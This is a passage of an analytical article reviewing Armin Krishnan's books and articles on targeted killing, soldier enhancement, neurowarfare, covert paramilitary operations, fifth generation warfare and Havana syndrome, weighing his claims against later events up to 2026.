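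At the conference, the governments agreed to start drafting international rules, but the United States and Russia have both resisted binding ones. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, calls the result minimal because the convention's 128 members could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

Krishnan's prediction that the major powers would block a complete ban has held so far. The drafters will also have to define an autonomous weapon and decide which roles to permit, which he called the most pressing question in 2010. Even a binding protocol would probably not cover the use he feared most in 2013, since the convention deals with armed conflict, not with how governments police their own people.

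## What has he written about since Killer Robots?

Since *Killer Robots*, Krishnan has published five books, which focus more on ways of using force that a government can deny than on robots. Their claims are harder to check than those in his earlier work because much of the evidence is secret.

### Killing people by name

In 2010 Krishnan called on the West to stop targeted killing, which he compared with the Phoenix Program, a CIA-backed effort in the Vietnam War to capture or kill the Viet Cong's organizers. In his German book *Gezielte Tötung* (2012), whose subtitle means "the individualization of war", he argues that states which once fought each other's armies now hunt particular people.

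He defines targeted killing as a form of warfare in which a state systematically kills selected individuals to reach an important political or military goal. Unlike an assassination, which is a single event, it is a series of killings. Typically, officials choose the target through a formal process with legal advice, and the killing takes place in a country that theirs is not formally at war with. They present it as a way to prevent future attacks, not as revenge.

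Krishnan distrusts the term "targeted killing", which does not exist in international law and which he thinks governments use to make political murder sound lawful. The label "terrorist" is equally unreliable, since South Africa's apartheid government applied it to Nelson Mandela. His best argument is that killing a person on a kill list is closer to an execution than to police work or combat, because an official picked the person in advance. Police may shoot a hostage-taker because of what he is doing at that moment, and soldiers may kill enemy fighters because they are at war with them. A defender could reply that killing one commander is better than bombing his whole unit, and Krishnan does discuss whether limiting war to a few guilty people might make it fairer.

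He sees the clearest sign of the change in the growth of the American drone fleet, from about 50 in 2000 to more than 5,500 roughly ten years later. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 340 of the drones were as big as manned aircraft. The rest were the size of model planes, and troops mostly used them for scouting.

By 2013 Krishnan regarded targeted killing as a strategic dead end. In his book on the subject, he separates the question of whether a killing prevents an attack from the question of whether killings win a war. He also covers mistakes, such as the 1973 case in Lillehammer, Norway, where Israeli agents shot a waiter they took for a Palestinian militant. The last chapter covers the danger that other states will copy the practice or that it will escalate into open war.

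Targeted killing has had mixed results since then. The Taliban lost many commanders and still retook Afghanistan in 2021. But in September 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and much of its senior command, and two months later a badly weakened Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire. Israel was also bombing and invading Lebanon, so the killings don't fully explain the outcome, but "dead end" seems too strong for that case. Vietnam is also an unclear example. The United States lost the war, but Saigon fell in 1975 to North Vietnam's regular army, not to the Viet Cong network that Phoenix had attacked.

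### Changing the soldier

Krishnan returned to robots in an essay that Robohub republished as *Robots, soldiers and cyborgs* (2014). He found progress on autonomous military robots surprisingly slow. Humanoid prototypes were not intelligent enough for combat, and both they and powered suits for soldiers lacked a portable power source. Brain research was moving faster. He concluded that people should perhaps worry less about the Pentagon's robots than about what military technology would do to human beings.

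Krishnan asked whether soldiers may still resign after an army has spent millions of dollars upgrading their bodies and minds, and what happens to a democratic society when the state gives a few people superhuman abilities. In a 2015 book chapter, he connected these questions with his first subject by considering enhanced soldiers as contractors. A private military company would presumably pay well for upgrades that taxpayers had already funded.

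So far, robots have mattered more in war than the super soldiers he described. Russia and Ukraine have sent enormous numbers of drones into battle, and no army is known to have anything like those soldiers.

### Neurowarfare

Krishnan's book *Military Neuroscience and the Coming Age of Neurowarfare* came out in 2016, although Routledge prints 2017 as the copyright year. His article *Attack on the Brain* (2016) sets out much of the argument. He uses "neurowarfare" in two senses. The first is the use of neuroscience in war and security, either to strengthen one's own soldiers or to impair or influence an opponent. The second is war in "neurospace", a new domain comparable to air or cyberspace, in which one side wins by controlling what the other perceives, feels and wants. Krishnan thinks neurowarfare could act on the brain directly, without having to persuade people through words and pictures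 as propaganda does.

Some ways of enhancing soldiers already existed when Krishnan wrote about them. The US Air Force had given pilots stimulants since the Second World War. It had also tested devices that stimulate the brain from outside the head, and reportedly found that they helped pilots pick out targets in radar images. In experiments with brain-computer interfaces, a paralyzed person had moved a cursor by imagining the movement, and a monkey had used a robotic arm to get food. Helmets that control a soldier's mood with ultrasound, and soldiers who talk to each other by thought, were still research projects. Krishnan also repeated a forecast that brain-computer interfaces might make the mouse and keyboard obsolete as early as 2020, which did not happen.

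The existing weapons for attacking people were cruder. They could hurt people, blind them or put them to sleep, but could not plant an idea or change anyone's loyalty. In 2002 Russian security forces used a fentanyl-based gas to knock out Chechen hostage-takers in a Moscow theater, and 128 hostages died, which Krishnan blames on late and wrong medical care. The US military had lasers that blind people temporarily, a loudspeaker that is still painful at a hundred meters, and a microwave beam that makes skin feel as if it is burning from at least 300 meters away.

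Krishnan accepted that most other energy weapons against people were still hypothetical. Scientists have known since the 1960s that pulsed microwaves can make a person hear clicks, but beaming voices into an enemy's head is much more ambitious. So is spraying a hostile population with oxytocin, a hormone linked to trust, or changing the mood of a whole district with radio waves. Some of his evidence for these weapons is poor. He relies on a *Daily Mail* article about a Russian "zombie" gun for the claims that low-frequency waves might put commands into someone's thoughts and that strong microwaves might drive people to suicide.

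He suggests that academics write more about enhancement than about attacks because armies keep research on attacks secret. That may be true, but secrecy can also protect bad ideas, as he acknowledges by citing Steven Aftergood's complaint that nonsense can flourish in secret Pentagon programs.

His argument about deterrence is better, since it doesn't depend on any particular device. A threat deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it and believes it. A state with a neuroweapon has good reasons to hide it, because announcing it could start an arms race and would help others find a defense. Voters in the attacked state won't support open retaliation for an attack they don't know about, so their government can only respond in secret, which risks escalation. Krishnan wanted governments to say in advance when they would use neuroweapons and how they would respond to them. He thought a promise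 not to use them first might make sense, as existing treaties on chemical and biological weapons may not cover them.

The journal's editor, Damon Coletta, wrote that the article "lays the groundwork for a new specialty field of defense studies", but editors tend to praise their lead articles.

### Why secret wars fail

In *Why Paramilitary Operations Fail* (2018), Krishnan studied 25 operations since 1949 in which the United States supported rebels abroad. He explains that the sponsor of such an operation gives an irregular force money, weapons, training or intelligence, and sometimes extra fighters. The operation is covert because the sponsor hides its own role, although the fighting is usually visible.

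He counts an operation as a success if the rebels won on the battlefield. Eight of the 25 did, but four of those needed more direct American military intervention. East Carolina University's *New Book Forthcoming from Armin Krishnan* gives three successes without direct intervention, not four, but it dates from when he was still editing the manuscript. By either count, less than a fifth of the operations fulfilled the usual hope that rebels will win with only secret help. He thinks even the successes were highly problematic, because they tended to bring incompetent and corrupt governments to power.

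Krishnan explains the failures with principal-agent theory, in which a principal hires an agent to do a job but can't fully watch or control the work, like a homeowner with a builder. In a secret war the chain is longer, and everyone in it has their own aims. Congress and the White House rely on the national security agencies, the agencies rely on partner states, and the partner states often deal with the rebels. Krishnan likens this to a contractor, a subcontractor and a sub-subcontractor.

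Krishnan analyzed Syria, one of his cases, in "Controlling Partners and Proxies in Pro-Insurgency Paramilitary Operations," an article summarized by East Carolina University. The United States had to leave the main tasks to partners and rebels whose goals differed from its own. Washington wanted to pressure President Bashar al-Assad and later to defeat Islamic State, for example, while Turkey cared at least as much about containing the Kurds. In 2016, rebels armed by the CIA fought Kurdish-led forces backed by the Pentagon.

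Secrecy makes all this worse because a government that wants to deny its role sends few of its own people, so it sees less of what the rebels do and has less power to stop them. Krishnan argues that the main purpose of the secrecy is often to keep the American public from knowing, and that it also protects officials from legal trouble. He calls the aftermath the disposal problem: trained fighters join other wars, nobody collects the weapons, and smuggling routes set up for arms later carry drugs.

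Eight out of 25 is a poor record, but it doesn't show that secrecy caused the failures. Presidents often choose covert action to avoid the losses and expense of open war when doing nothing would look too weak, so many of these conflicts may have been hard to win by any method. A fairer test would compare covert and open support for rebels in similar wars. His measure of success can also be hard to apply. In Syria, rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, about seven years after the CIA ended its program, but the group that led them was then on the US list of terrorist organizations.

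Krishnan thought "smart" weapons might let a sponsor keep some control over how the rebels it backs use them, perhaps by switching off a missile that has fallen into the wrong hands.

### Fifth generation warfare

In *Fifth Generation Warfare* (2024), Krishnan moved on to conflicts that may involve no open violence. The name extends a scheme that William Lind and four American officers proposed in 1989. First-generation armies fought in lines and columns, second-generation armies relied on massed firepower, and third-generation armies relied on maneuver. In the fourth generation, fighters without a clear front line try to make the enemy collapse from within.

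Krishnan uses the term "fifth generation warfare" for a campaign against a whole society without physical force, often waged by non-state groups. The attackers work in secret, manipulate proxies, exploit identity and culture, and spread disinformation to change how people behave. The line "You never knew you were at war" opens a description quoted in elze's sympathetic newsletter article, *Neuroweapons and Fifth Generation Warfare (5GW)*.

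Krishnan compared fifth generation warfare with two better-known ideas in *Fifth Generation Warfare, Hybrid Warfare, and Gray Zone Conflict* (2022). He argued that all three have the same intellectual roots but suggest different things about the nature of conflict, and that each is useful. Roughly, "gray zone" places a conflict between peace and war, and "hybrid warfare" refers to a mixture of methods. "Fifth generation warfare" emphasizes hidden manipulation of what a society believes.

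Other writers doubt that such labels are useful. *Blurred Lines* (2020) proposes dropping "gray zone" and "hybrid war" on the grounds that they distort how Americans think about war and peace. *The Elephant and the Six Blind Men* (2025), from the Indian military think tank CLAWS, complains that people use these terms, including "fifth generation warfare," loosely and interchangeably as buzzwords.

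People use "hybrid warfare" in nearly opposite senses. According to Wither (2023), in *Hybrid Warfare Revisited*, it refers to coercion below the level of conventional military conflict. But Krishnan noted in his 2018 book that people sometimes use it for support to rebels that has become part of a conventional military operation.

Another problem with "fifth generation warfare" is that if a perfect attack leaves its victims unaware of it, a lack of evidence can't count against the claim that one happened. Ordinary political anger may also be mistaken for an enemy's work. Krishnan applies the idea to conflicts from the Arab Spring to the war in Ukraine, but Tunisians and Egyptians had many reasons of their own to rise against their rulers, and Russia has fought in Ukraine largely with artillery, missiles and drones.

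His remedy is more convincing than the label. In a passage that elze quotes, he argues that society can resist such attacks only "by strengthening the freedom of the mind", not through more government control.

### Havana syndrome

His latest book, *Havana Syndrome* (2025), also centers on the difficulty of recognizing a hidden attack. Krishnan argues that an unknown kind of directed energy weapon, using either sound or electromagnetic waves, most likely caused the syndrome's symptoms. A shorter summary from the publisher leaves out "most likely" and presents the weapons as fact.

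He traces work on such weapons back to at least the 1960s. For years the Soviet Union directed microwaves at the US embassy in Moscow, the so-called Moscow Signal, and he thinks this may have been the first series of covert attacks on American diplomats. Krishnan considers Russia or China the most likely culprit, because some of the incidents seem to fit their interests and both would have the technology. Those are good reasons to suspect them, but they don't show that either country attacked anyone. He also links the incidents to what NATO analysts call cognitive warfare, which the publisher presents as speculation about the attackers' purpose.

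Hundreds of American officials have reported symptoms since 2016, but the cause is disputed. Most described about 30 seconds of loud, strange noise and pressure in the ears, according to The Washington Times (2026). Afterwards they reported problems such as ringing in the ears, dizziness, nausea and trouble thinking.

Krishnan's thesis got some support in 2022 from a panel of outside experts, which considered pulsed radio waves a plausible explanation for some cases. But *Complementary Efforts on Anomalous Health Incidents*, from the US intelligence director's office, explains that the panel was asked to examine possible mechanisms, not to decide who was responsible. Its conclusion therefore doesn't show that anyone actually used pulsed radio waves.

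The intelligence agencies mostly rejected the idea of an attack. In March 2023 the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023) gave their joint view that a foreign adversary was "very unlikely" to be responsible. They thought existing medical conditions, ordinary illnesses and environmental factors were probably the cause. When the council released the *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025) in January 2025, five of the seven agencies involved still held that view, according to Voice of America. The Washington Times reports that the other two put the chance of a foreign role at "roughly even".

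Medical studies have not settled the matter. In 2018 doctors at the University of Pennsylvania examined 21 people from the Havana embassy and found signs resembling concussion, though none had suffered a blow to the head. In 2024 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) compared more than 80 affected people with healthy volunteers and found no consistent sign of brain injury on scans. The patients did have more fatigue, depression and post-traumatic stress, and some had poor balance. The NIH later stopped the research because some participants said they had felt pressured to join. That is a serious ethical failing, but it doesn't by itself make the scans wrong. Normal scans also don't rule out an injury that had healed or was too subtle to see.

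The patients may also not all have the same condition. In *Evaluating Anomalous Health Incidents of the Havana Syndrome*, Giordano (2025) notes that they report different symptoms and that doctors have no standard tool for assessing them. Giordano is a neuroscientist, and Krishnan quoted his remark that the brain is "the next battlespace" at the start of his own 2016 article. Giordano takes a link to directed energy seriously. If the cases have different causes, a weapon could have caused a few of them even if illness or stress explains most, and a single conclusion about all of them would be misleading.

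In June 2026 the outgoing director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, withdrew the 2023 and 2025 assessments. According to an official quoted by The Washington Times, she found that analysts had left out evidence that didn't support their conclusions, misrepresented sources and relied on "an ethically flawed medical study". Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, had been pressing for the withdrawal, and called the assessments "flawed, fraudulent, and manufactured" in his *Chairman Crawford Statement on Director Gabbard's Recall* (2026). In a 2024 report, the committee had already accused the agencies of obstructing its inquiry.

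The withdrawal removes the main official finding against Krishnan, but flaws in the argument that there was no attack are not evidence that there was one. Lillis's *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'* describes deep divisions over the issue within the intelligence agencies, and Gabbard ordered more work on it. The dispute supports part of what Krishnan wrote about deterrence in 2016, since a government that can't agree whether an attack took place can hardly threaten to punish the attacker.

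In July 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had paid affected staff nearly $3 million and had put "Directed Energy Bio-Effects" into the name of its investigating team. Michael Aaron Cody, in *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026), takes this as a sign that the government regards directed energy as a security concern. It probably does, but the payments don't show that a weapon caused the injuries, because staff can qualify for compensation without proof of who or what harmed them. By December Iowa Public Radio had published an interview about another book on the subject under the headline *'The Havana Syndrome' authors detail mysterious attacks on U.S. diplomats and spies* (2026), although investigators had still not publicly established that the incidents were attacks.
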